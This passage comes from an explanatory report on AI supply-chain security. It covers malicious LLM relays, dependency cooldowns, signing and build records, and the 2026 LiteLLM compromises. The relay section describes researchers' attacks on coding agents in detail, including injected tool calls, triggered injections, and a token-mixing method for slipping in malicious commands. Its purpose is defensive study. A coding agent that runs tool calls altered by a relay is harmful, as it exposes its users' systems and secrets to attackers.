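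Pinning can also leave users with old flaws. Version 1.82.6, the last clean release before the attack, and version 1.83.0, the clean release of 30 March, both contained the SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM's key check. LiteLLM fixed it in 1.83.7. An operator who pinned either version in March and never updated would have avoided the malware but remained open to attack by anyone who knew about the flaw.

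PyPI recommends a dependency cooldown, in which the installer ignores any release less than, say, three days old. This would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM, since PyPI quarantined them within hours. Urgent security fixes need an exception, or the cooldown would delay them too. A cooldown works only if somebody discovers the malware during the wait. In March, PyPI received 13 reports from worried users, but malware that attracted less attention could have remained available for more than three days.

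## Relays that change requests or answers

Calder could buy access to models from a relay, a third-party service that resells it, instead of running its own gateway. Research papers usually call these services routers. Relays often charge less than the model providers, accept more kinds of payment, and serve regions where a provider doesn't sell, but the relay's operator may be the attacker.

### Why encryption doesn't help

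Like a gateway, a relay has to decrypt everything it forwards. Calder's assistant would connect to it over TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic. TLS protects data only until it reaches the address Calder has entered, which is the relay's. The relay reads the request as plain text, then sends it to the model provider over a second encrypted connection. It also decrypts the answer before returning it to the assistant.

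Stricter checks on the connection don't change this. If Calder pinned the relay's certificate, it would know it was talking to the relay it had chosen, but not whether the relay had passed on the provider's answer unchanged.

A request can pass through relays that the customer doesn't know about. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives the example of a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, who buys from an aggregator that uses OpenRouter, a large relay. If one relay alters a request, honest relays further along can't detect the change.

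A dishonest relay could harm Calder in five ways:

| Misconduct | What the relay does | What Calder might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model substitution | Uses a cheaper model and labels the answer with the name of the one Calder ordered | Worse answers to hard questions |
| Altered content | Adds an instruction to the question, or changes 1.2 bar to 2.5 bar in the answer | A wrong answer, if somebody checks it |
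| Altered tool call | Changes the address to which the courier tool sends a return | A valid request with the wrong details |
| Theft of secrets | Copies customers' messages and any keys in them, then forwards everything unchanged | Nothing in the traffic |
| False billing | Reports more tokens than the request used | A higher count than the provider would report |

A relay may legitimately convert a request to another provider's format, reuse a stored answer, or switch to a backup model that the customer has agreed to. An answer that differs from the provider's therefore warrants investigation but doesn't prove misconduct.

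### 428 relays from marketplaces and public lists

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid relays from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each relay in a sandbox, gave it realistic programming tasks, and executed every tool call the relay returned. They counted a relay as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call to use a command or package under an attacker's control. They also planted Amazon cloud credentials and a cryptocurrency key where the relays could see them, and watched for anyone using them.

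| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only after a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the relays in the study injected code. One of the 28 paid relays did so, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%, so the study can't show whether paid relays are safer.

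One of the two relays with triggers did nothing malicious during the first 50 requests. The other acted maliciously only when the agent was working on a Rust or Go project and seemed to be running commands without asking for approval. Other relays may have had triggers that the researchers never activated.

Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* gives the same figures, but other accounts differ. Risky Bulletin's *Malicious LLM proxy routers found in the wild* counts 28 malicious relays, apparently by adding 9, 2 and 17, although the two with triggers are already included in the nine. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 18 relays that abused credentials, probably by adding the cryptocurrency theft to the 17. The same relay could also have both injected code and used a credential,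 so the number of different relays that misbehaved is between 18 and 27.

Most of these relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free ones. The study didn't cover services for large companies, so its 2% isn't an estimate for relays in general.

### What coding agents do with an altered command

Liu and colleagues also built their own malicious relay and found that altered tool calls reached four popular agents in a valid form at least 99.6% of the time. They didn't measure how often the agents ran those calls, and an altered call does harm only if the agent runs it.

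Fu and colleagues did so in July 2026. They put a relay of their own between the model and four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) and used 400 malicious samples written by hand. The relay interfered at four levels of subtlety:

1. It discarded the model's answer and sent only a malicious tool call.
2. It kept the answer and added a malicious call at the end.
3. It inserted the call and had a language model rewrite the explanation to match.
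4. It generated a new answer in which the malicious call emerged token by token.

For the fourth level, the relay runs the same model twice in parallel. One copy sees only the user's task, while the other also sees the original answer, the malicious call and an instruction to steer towards it. At each step, the relay mixes their probabilities for the next token:

P(next token) = α · P(injected) + (1 − α) · P(clean)

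Raising α makes the malicious call more likely but moves the text further from what the model would normally write. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers don't usually supply in full, so it probably suits a relay that runs an open model itself.

Without added protection, all four agents had a defence success rate of 0% at every attack level. Even the crudest attack worked, because an agent has no copy of the provider's original answer to compare with the one it receives. The researchers controlled the relay, so the result doesn't measure how often relays turn malicious.

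### Twenty relays that sell current models

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a different part of the market that October. They chose 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, had an English interface, and took small payments by credit card or PayPal. Ten charged at least 5% less than the official price, nine charged about the same, and one charged more.

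To look for model substitution, the team chose 25 questions for each model. The official version usually answered these questions correctly, and at least two of three cheaper models usually got them wrong. The team put each question to the relay and the official service five times, then compared the shares of correct answers. They flagged a relay if the difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (q < 0.05), or if the evidence was weaker (q < 0.15) but the gap was at least 20 percentage points. At the relay with the largest gap, "Opus 5" answered 40.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% at the official service.

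The test flagged seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the other ten. To judge this difference, suppose that price had nothing to do with it. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine of the 20 relays get a flag, all equally likely on that assumption. In 5,860 of them, at least seven of the nine are low-price relays, and in another 5,860, at least seven are from the other group:

p = (5,860 + 5,860) / 167,960 ≈ 0.07

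A split this uneven would arise by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. A stricter count of flags gave seven against one and p = 0.02, but the team added this comparison after the first missed the threshold and warns against treating it as stronger evidence. They also didn't choose the relays at random, and they enlarged the sample after seeing results from a low-price pilot. The pattern is suggestive, but a buyer can't rely on price to pick an honest relay.

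A flag doesn't prove that the relay substituted a model, because added instructions can also lower the score. In an early pilot, Opus got 20 of 40 questions right, but 6 when the team told it to decline questions it couldn't answer.

Passing the test doesn't prove that every answer came from the requested model, either. The researchers simulated relays that secretly replaced some answers with a cheaper model's. The table shows how often the test flagged these relays.

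| Model ordered | Cheaper model used | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

A relay could replace a quarter of Astra's answers with those of the cheaper related model Luna and go undetected 96% of the time. Real detection rates may be even lower, because the team chose questions that these particular cheaper models got wrong.

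Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine were flagged both times, five only the first time, and two only the second. One relay that charged the official price passed the first Astra test and failed the second. In the second test, it sometimes answered that Super Bowl LX, which took place in February 2026, hadn't happened yet, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. The relay may have started sending part of its traffic to an older model. Small gaps can also come and go by chance, and the team didn't measure how often that happens.

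### Banned tool calls and extra tokens

To check for altered content, researchers in the same study asked the relays for code and installation instructions. They used software to search 3,332 responses from the two rounds for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses, then reviewed everything it flagged. They confirmed no injections.

Some relays returned tool calls they shouldn't have. The requests offered a dummy tool and told the model not to use it, but in the first round four relays returned 30 calls to it, 24 of them from one relay. A fifth relay returned two web searches although the request had offered no tools. The official services returned no calls, and neither did the relays in the second round. The calls were harmless and may have come from faulty format conversion, but they show that Calder can't rely on an instruction in the request to keep a tool switched off and needs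 its own software to reject the calls.

To check billing, the team compared the input tokens each relay reported with the official count for the same request. Five relays reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens. For one question to Astra, the official count was 36, but three relays reported 4,416 or 4,418. A relay could produce such a constant surplus by adding a long hidden instruction to every request or by inflating its counts.

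Six relays let customers check their balance automatically, and all six had charged for exactly the tokens they reported, at their listed prices. Only one of these was among the five with large surpluses, so it is the only relay known to have billed for the extra tokens. It charged $1.50 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.15 per million cached ones (text it had stored from earlier requests). For the 36-token question, that gives:

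- official count: 36 × $1.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.00005
- reported count: (194 × $1.50 + 4,224 × $0.15) / 1,000,000 = $0.00092

The customer paid about 17 times as much for the input as the official count would have cost at the same prices. The extra charge is tiny for one question but applies to every request. A customer who checked only the price per token would not have noticed it.

### Why the two studies can both be right

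Liu and colleagues found nine relays that injected malicious code, while Wu and colleagues confirmed no injections. But even if 2.1% of the relays in the market Wu and colleagues studied were injecting code, a sample of 20 would contain none of them about 65% of the time (0.979^20).

The tests also gave the relays different opportunities to misbehave. Liu and colleagues ran agents that executed commands and handled planted secrets. Wu and colleagues sent separate, harmless requests and executed nothing, so their tests would not have triggered a relay that acts only when an agent has automatic approval. They also didn't test for theft of secrets, the most common misconduct in the earlier study.

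### What sampling can miss

The earlier formula for n clean components also applies to testing. If a relay changes requests or answers in a share r of sessions, the probability that n independent tests all look normal is (1 − r)^n. With r = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. With r = 0.1%, the probability for 300 tests rises to 74%, and Calder would need about 3,000 tests to reduce it to 5%.

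Wu and colleagues use the same reasoning to put an upper limit of 0.09%, with 95% confidence, on the rate of injections they could have confirmed across all the relays pooled. Each relay supplied roughly 170 responses, so the limit for any single relay is about 1.8%. Both limits assume independent responses and do not cover injections that the screening would have missed.

The formula fails if the relay misbehaves selectively. A relay that waits for 50 requests before misbehaving will pass any number of ten-request tests if each test uses a new account. If the relay can detect tests, r is zero during testing, and no number of tests will expose it. Testing can catch careless or frequent misconduct but can't prove that a relay is honest.

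### Checks at the customer's end

Since Calder can't establish in advance that a relay is honest, it could check each tool call before running it. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on artificial data, which *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* summarises:

- A policy gate blocks commands that download from unapproved websites or install unapproved packages. It stopped all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. However, an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time, for instance by placing the malware on an approved website.
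- Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. It flagged 89% of plain injections but only 50% of those that swapped a package for one with a similar name, and raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless calls. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, it caught 43.5% of plain injections and almost none of the swapped packages.
- A log records every request and response, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. It prevents nothing, but after an incident it shows what the relay saw and returned.

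Fu and colleagues tested a list of permitted actions and a review by a second model, both with Claude Code. Each reduced the attacks in some settings, but neither prevented them entirely. If Calder also reached the reviewing model through the relay, the relay could change the result of the review too.

The policy gate is worth having because it stops simple attacks with little overhead, though someone has to keep its lists up to date. None of these checks can protect a secret that Calder has already sent, so Calder would have to remove secrets from its requests or deal directly with the provider.

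### Answers signed by the provider

A digital signature would let Calder detect changes to an answer. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign the model's name, the tool call and its details, and a random number the customer sent with the request. The random number stops a relay from reusing an old signed answer. Calder's software would refuse any tool call without a valid signature. As of April 2026, the researchers knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls.

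Signing answers would expose an altered tool call, and also a substituted model if the provider labels its models honestly. But if a relay added an instruction to Calder's request, the provider would sign a genuine answer to the altered request. The signature would also have to cover the request, so that Calder could see that the provider had answered a different one. Even an honest relay would break the signature if it converted the answer into another format, unless it also passed on the signed original.

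Signatures can't stop a relay from stealing data in a request, because the relay reads the request before the provider signs anything. They also don't rule out false billing. Wu and colleagues point out that signing an answer doesn't verify the bill, and signing a token count doesn't prove that the count is correct.

### AEGIS and attested forwarding

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents AEGIS, a relay design that stops the operator from reading or changing requests and needs no help from the provider. It uses an enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. A request passes through it in four steps:

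1. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement containing a hash of the exact program running in the enclave.
2. Software on Calder's side compares that hash with the one for the published program. If they differ, it sends nothing.
3. If they match, it sends the request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
4. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a list built into the program, and returns the answer unchanged.

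The rest of the relay stays outside the enclave, where the operator can still choose among provider accounts, limit usage and send bills. In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked injection, package swapping, triggered attacks and the theft of secrets, all of which had succeeded against an ordinary relay. It added about 6 milliseconds per request.

Calder would still have to trust the enclave hardware and the company behind it. The design doesn't defend against attacks that extract secrets from an enclave physically or through side effects such as timing. It also assumes that the provider is honest and the certificates identifying the provider are genuine.

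An attestation proves which program is running but doesn't prove that it is safe, so someone must read the code and confirm that it produces the expected hash. AEGIS makes this easier by keeping the code that handles requests to 851 lines. In a trial with ten planted faults, one AI coding agent found all ten and another found eight, so Calder would be unwise to rely on a single automated audit.

The operator can still see the length and timing of each message, which account Calder uses, and how many tokens it consumes. The operator can also block requests or overcharge, although Calder could compare its bill with any token count in the provider's unaltered answer. If the list of approved destinations includes another relay, that relay can read everything.

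A relay operator who profits from swapping models or selling customers' data has no reason to adopt AEGIS, so it protects Calder only if Calder refuses to use relays without it.

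## What hashes, signatures and build records prove

Like the attestation in AEGIS, the hashes, signatures and build records that come with downloaded files can't show that a program is safe.

### Four claims about a file

Before Calder's engineers install a new version of their gateway, they might want evidence for four claims:

- Unchanged: the file is identical, byte for byte, to one that somebody recorded earlier.
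- Signed: somebody able to use a particular identity, such as a key or an account, approved exactly these bytes.
- Built: a particular process produced these bytes from particular source code.
- Safe: running the file won't do anything Calder would have refused to allow.

Hashes, signatures and build records can show that a file is unchanged, who signed it and how it was built. These facts about its past don't establish that it is safe, because safety depends on what the file does when it runs.

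| Evidence | Unchanged | Signed | Built | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash from a trusted list | Yes, since somebody made the list | No | No | No |
| Signature | Yes, since the signing | Yes, if nobody else could use the identity | No | No |
| Signed build record | Yes, since the build | Yes, by the build service | Yes, if the build service is sound | No |

### Hashing

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, which allows about 10^77 possible hashes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash. Calder can therefore hash its download, compare the result with a recorded value, and reject the file if they differ.

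The recorded hash has to come from somewhere the attacker couldn't change. StepSecurity found that one of the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 listed its malicious file in the package's own record of contents, with a valid SHA-256 hash. Whoever added the file had also supplied the hash, so checking one against the other would not have detected the tampering.

### Signing with a stored key

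With hashes alone, Calder needs a trustworthy value for every release. With signatures, it needs only the maker's public key.

1. The maker creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other.
2. For each release, the maker's software hashes the file and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature.
3. Calder's software hashes its download and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

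An example with small numbers shows how this works in RSA, an older signing method. The public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. "Mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33.

- signing: 4^7 mod 33 = 16
- checking: 16^3 mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash

If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, so the signature fails. Anyone can work out the private key here by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

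After the March attack, LiteLLM began using a program called Cosign to sign its Docker images with a stored key. According to LiteLLM's *Verify Docker Image Signature*, a successful check means that Cosign validated the claims in the signature and verified the signature against the specified public key. The check does not test what the image does when it runs.

Users also need a safe way to get the public key. LiteLLM offered it at a fixed commit (one exact state of the source code) or under a release tag. The tag is easier to read, but it relies on repository rules that stop people from moving tags, and someone with owner permissions can turn those rules off.

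A stored key also remains dangerous after a theft. Whoever copies it can sign new files until users stop accepting it.

### Keyless signing through Sigstore

Sigstore, the open-source project behind Cosign, offers a way to sign without keeping a key. "Keyless" signing does use a key, but only for one signing:

1. The release software creates a new pair of keys.
2. It gets an identity token from a login provider. For an automated release, GitHub can issue a token naming the repository and the workflow, which is the script of release steps being run.
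3. Sigstore's certificate service checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity for about ten minutes.
4. The software signs the file's hash and discards the private key.
5. The software records the signature in a public log designed so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

Calder's software would check the signature, compare the identity in the certificate with the one it expects, and confirm from the log that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. Comparing the identities is essential because anyone with a suitable online account can get a certificate and produce a valid signature.

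The log also lets a maker look for signatures in its name that it didn't authorise. This helps only if somebody is watching it.

### Short-lived publishing credentials

Publishing a package takes a separate permission. The March attackers had LiteLLM's long-lived PyPI token, which let them upload releases without changing its source code. PyPI recommends replacing such tokens with Trusted Publishers. LiteLLM and Telnyx, another victim of that campaign, have since adopted them.

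A project using this system registers its release workflow with PyPI. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity. PyPI compares the statement with the registration and, if they match, issues an upload token that soon expires, so an attacker who finds it in an old log can't use it.

PyPI can also attach an attestation to a release published this way, so users can tell when a later release didn't come through the usual workflow. Users who checked would have noticed a repeat of the March attack.

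### Build records and SLSA levels

A build attestation lists the service that built a file, the source code and instructions it used, and the hash of the result. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open standard, grades these attestations by how hard they are to falsify.

| Build level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | The maker supplies a record of the build | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
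| 2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record | Changes to the file or record after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build's own steps | A malicious build step that tries to forge the record |

A build can reach Level 3 without anyone reviewing its source code. If someone with the right permissions uses a Level 3 service to build malware, the malware will come with an accurate build record. The user still has to compare the source in the record with the source they expected.

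LiteLLM announced after March that it was adding SLSA build records to its release process, hoping this would let users be confident that releases were "safe and from us". The records are at most good evidence that a release came from LiteLLM, not that it is safe.

### Signing a model made of many files

Calder's base model might be a folder containing 30 files of weights, a configuration file and a chat template. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could leave one out or combine files from different releases, and every signature would still be valid.

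The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a model-signing tool that signs the whole folder. It hashes every file, lists the file names and hashes, and signs the list with either a stored key or Sigstore. Calder's software can then hash the folder again and reject it if any file has been changed, removed or added.

Checking the bundle's signature against the publisher's identity would catch the attacker in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, who leaves the weights alone and alters the code around them. The attacker could sign the altered bundle, but only under another identity. The signature does not reveal a backdoor that the publisher trained into the weights, and it does not record where the model or its data came from unless the publisher adds that information.

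It also protects only people who check it, and Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that such checks are common.

### From a valid signature to a safe component

People often reason that if they trust the source and the signature is valid, the component is safe. Applied to a LiteLLM release, the full argument needs five premises:

1. LiteLLM's developers are honest and competent.
2. The release carries a valid signature from LiteLLM.
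3. Only LiteLLM's developers can cause LiteLLM's release process to sign something.
4. They let it sign only files built from code they have reviewed.
5. Code that honest, competent developers have reviewed is safe.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true, but checking the signature establishes only that it is valid. The others concern people, accounts and working habits, which a user usually cannot examine.

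On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM reports, the project's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

### How the attacker got a genuine signature

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's root-cause report, begins five months earlier, on 27 May, when someone at the company put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal deployment of an experimental platform for running coding agents. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

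On 10 October, the attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token. The platform needed a token to propose code changes, and somebody had given it one that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's powers. GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker could make even sensitive changes without a second factor.

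The attacker then ran code in LiteLLM's build system to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers who could approve changes. With three identities, the attacker could propose a change under one name and approve it under another. They tried this on the repository that controls releases, so that it would fetch the code from somewhere else. Its approval rules were too strict, so they used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

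The substitute source was a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The real repository is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. The attackers used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. LiteLLM's genuine workflow then built the malicious code and signed the result, which looked legitimate, according to Ankura (2026).

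The argument fails for this release because it wrongly assumes that only the developers can get a file signed. The signature was valid, and nobody has suggested that the developers were dishonest, but they hadn't reviewed the code because they didn't know the release was happening.

Better control of the accounts would make that premise true, but the last one would still be false because LiteLLM's legitimate releases had already included the SQL injection flaw.

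### The first explanation was wrong

During the investigation, LiteLLM gave a different account, which Help Net Security and other outlets repeated. It said the attacker had probably entered an internal copy of the gateway through a recently patched flaw and taken the GitHub tokens from its logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes included a user's token in a response, and the gateway could have logged it.

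Wang's report replaced this explanation, attributing the attack to the unrevoked master key. LiteLLM left the early updates online with a notice that some of their assumptions were inaccurate or incomplete. Upgrading the gateway wouldn't have kept this attacker out, but revoking the key in May would have closed the route they used.

### Why the March safeguards failed

LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after March. Dholakia and Jaff planned separate environments for tests, security scans and publishing, so that a compromised scanner couldn't read the publishing token again. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the other main changes. The table combines these with Wang's account of October.

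| Safeguard | What it was good for | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Separate build environments | Keeps publishing credentials away from other tools | The attacker used the publishing process itself |
| Trusted Publishers | Leaves no long-lived PyPI token to steal | The registered workflow made the upload |
| Signed Docker images | Exposes images altered after signing | The workflow signed the malicious image |
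| Fixed Docker version tags | Stops anyone from replacing an old release | The attacker published a new version |
| Protected release repository | Blocks unapproved changes | The owner's token switched the protection off |
| Approval from an account tied to one device in the office | Stops a remote attacker from approving a release | The team had suspended the rule that week |

The team had suspended the device rule to publish fixes more often, and while it was suspended any two engineers could release a version. This made the attack easier, but the attack might have succeeded anyway. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the rule, though this would have left more traces.

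Most of the new safeguards would have hindered a repeat of the March attack, which depended on a stolen publishing token. They gave little protection against an attacker who controlled the owner's account, because the owner could change nearly all of the safeguards.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October, and on 15 November it announced that releases would use keyless signing. Keyless signing removes a key that a future intruder could copy. It wouldn't have prevented the October release, because the genuine workflow would have received a valid certificate. But an entry in Sigstore's public log at 4:40 a.m. California time could have triggered an alert.

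### The wrong repository in the build record

Help Net Security reports that the build records for the container image listed the attacker's repository as the source. Because the records were accurate, a user could have caught the substitution by requiring the source to be exactly BerriAI/litellm. An automated comparison would detect the extra hyphen in the attacker's repository name, which a person could easily overlook.

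This check would have caught this attack, but probably not a small variation on it. The attacker could have used the owner's token to put the malware in the genuine repository, and the build record would then have listed the expected source. Other developers would have been more likely to notice the change there, which may be why the attacker used a copy.

Users could also have compared the package with its public source. IT-Administrator reports that the official source code for 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, while the published package contained three extra files that ran whenever Python started. Some projects make their builds reproducible, meaning that anyone who builds the same source gets the same bytes and can compare hashes. Even without a reproducible build, comparing the package's file list with the source's would have shown the extra files.

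Calder would have to do all this before installing the package. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* notes that just running pip, Python's package installer, to inspect a suspect installation would start the malware.

### Pinning and lock files

Pinning a dependency to an exact version keeps a new release out until somebody chooses it. A lock file does this for every package an application installs, including the dependencies of its dependencies.

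PyPI warns that a lock file needs hashes as well as version numbers. The common command `pip freeze` writes only names and versions, so it doesn't produce a proper lock file. Tags on GitHub are weaker still because people can move them, as the attackers did with Trivy's in March. Docker tags such as "latest" have the same problem, and are meant to move. In October, "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to the malicious image for more than two and a half hours.

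A lock file pins whichever releases its maker selected, including malicious ones. If Calder's engineers had refreshed theirs at noon UTC on 21 October, it would have recorded the correct hash of the malicious release, and every later installation would have passed the hash check for as long as that release was available.

Fewer users seem to have installed new releases automatically in October than in March. The security company Wiz estimated that people downloaded the malicious version of LiteLLM about 49,000 times in the 101 minutes before PyPI quarantined it, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. Help Net Security puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 23 million downloads a week.

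- normal downloads: 23 million / 10,080 ≈ 2,280 per minute
- malicious downloads: 49,000 / 101 ≈ 485 per minute
- share taking the new release: 485 / 2,280 ≈ 21%

The same calculation for March gave 39% to 52%. Both attacks happened around midday UTC on a working day, so the time of day probably doesn't explain much of the fall. More users may have pinned their versions or set a waiting period. But the two download counts come from different organisations, and a difference in how they count could explain some of the fall.

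### Waiting before installing a new release

A waiting period, or dependency cooldown, helps if it lasts longer than a malicious release stays available. In the cases with published times, that wasn't long:

| Release | Time on PyPI |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx, March | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October | about 1 hour 40 minutes |

Waiting one day would have avoided all three, and waiting three days, as in PyPI's example, would have done no better. But these packages were widely used and their malware was obvious, and the table can't include undiscovered attacks. The two models with deliberately broken pickle files seem to have stayed on Hugging Face for more than eight months. Waiting a few days offers little protection when a package or model is obscure.

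Malware could still be discovered if everyone waited before installing updates, because discovery doesn't have to depend on victims noticing something odd. In October, several security companies identified the malware within six minutes of its publication, TecnoAndroid reports. LiteLLM didn't learn of the release until more than an hour after that. Users who waited a day to install updates would have been protected throughout, but the quick discovery wouldn't have helped anyone who installed them immediately.

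Delaying upgrades also delays security fixes. A flaw may have gone unnoticed for months, but attackers can use the published fix to find it. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents have made this worse because they can help an attacker turn a fix into an attack before users upgrade. For a gateway open to the internet, three extra days with a published flaw could be more dangerous than the small chance that a given release is malicious.

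Exempting security fixes from the waiting period removes much of this drawback. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, skip the wait for security updates by default. An attacker might disguise malware as an urgent fix to exploit this exemption. Calder could make that harder by requiring an engineer to compare any release offered as a security fix with its public source before installing it.

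LiteLLM responded by opening a private registry on 12 November. For the most severe flaws, the company plans to give organisations the fix there before it publishes the details. Organisations with access will be exposed for less time, but everyone else has to wait for the public fix. The arrangement also relies on nobody leaking or reverse-engineering the private fix.

Calder could reasonably wait a day before installing ordinary updates but apply fixes for known flaws at once. It would need to set the same rule for Docker images separately, since a waiting period in pip doesn't affect them.

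### The checks against four kinds of attack

| Check | File swapped after release | Stolen publishing token | Compromised pipeline | Maker malicious from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash | Stops it | Keeps the bad release out until the next upgrade | Keeps the bad release out until the next upgrade | No help |
| Signature from the expected maker | Stops it | Stops it, unless the thief can also sign | No help | No help |
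| Short-lived publishing credentials | No help | Make the token useless once it expires | No help | No help |
| Build record checked against the expected source | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the pipeline used another source | No help |
| Comparison with the public source | Stops it | Stops it if the source is clean | Stops it if the source is clean | Helps only if somebody reads the source |
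| Waiting period | No help with an old release | Works if somebody finds the malware in time | Works if somebody finds the malware in time | Works only if somebody finds the fault in time |

The table assumes that users run each check and stop the installation if one fails. The March attack on LiteLLM belongs in the column for stolen tokens, and the October one belongs in the column for compromised pipelines.

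A maker who is malicious from the start can pass almost every check without forging anything. Open-OSS, the account behind the false Privacy Filter, could have signed its files through Sigstore and published accurate build records. The signature would have correctly identified Open-OSS, and only users who knew to expect OpenAI would have had a reason to reject it. Calder has no other maker to expect for the German adapter, because the stranger who published it also made it.

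## Tracing where models and data came from

Suppose the maker of Calder's German adapter says it was trained on 20,000 customer-service conversations, but doesn't mention that the training data also included 200 poisoned examples. The file would still pass Calder's hash and signature checks, because nobody has altered the adapter since its maker published it.

The adapter's integrity is intact, but its maker has misstated its lineage, which is the chain of datasets and parent models behind it.

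In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) compare training a model to building software. Training data corresponds to the packages a program depends on, training code to its source code, and the trained model to the finished program. They argue that attackers already exploit this supply chain, and that users have to take publishers' descriptions of models at face value, with nothing to stop a publisher from lying. They recommend signing models as a first step, but acknowledge that a signature doesn't show how the model was made.

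Honest publishers also leave gaps in the record of where a model came from. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) searched the descriptions of derived models for the names of other models and found the correct parent among them in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. This figure covers only the description text, because the benchmark had removed the separate field where publishers can declare a parent.

Researchers who study how flaws spread depend on that field. Nguyen and colleagues used it to find the 419 models derived from flagged ones, so they would have missed any model whose publisher left the field blank or named the wrong parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) calls false patterns caused by missing records "lineage mirages". For example, a record may show that model C came from model B but omit a quantization step between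 them.

### What a bill of materials records

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software, now have fields for models and datasets.

| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Which file it is | Name, version, supplier and hashes | Name, version, supplier and hashes |
| Parent model | `pedigree`, which can list ancestors | A `descendantOf` relationship |
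| Training data | `datasets`, inside the model card | A `trainedOn` relationship to a dataset's entry |
| Training method | Learning approach and model architecture | `informationAboutTraining` and `hyperparameter` |
| Where a dataset came from | A description, with its owners and custodians | `dataCollectionProcess` and `dataPreprocessing` |
| Known limits | `technicalLimitations` | `limitation`, and `knownBias` for datasets |

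Software can check that a field is filled in and correctly formatted, but not that the entry is true. A short bill of materials for Calder's assistant should therefore separate what Calder has verified from what a supplier has only declared.

| Component | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Hash of the weights, matching the laboratory's signed list | Verified |
| Base model | Trained on public web text | Declared |
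| Chat template | Hash of the copy Calder reviewed | Verified |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Hash and date of the copy Calder used | Verified |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Conversations with real customers | Declared |
| German adapter | Hash of the file | Verified |
| German adapter | Made for Calder's base model | Declared |
| German adapter | Trained on 20,000 customer-service conversations | Declared |
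| Retrieval corpus | Address, date and hash of each document | Verified |
| Courier tool | Version running on the courier's server | Declared |
| Gateway | Package hash, and a build record naming the expected source | Verified |

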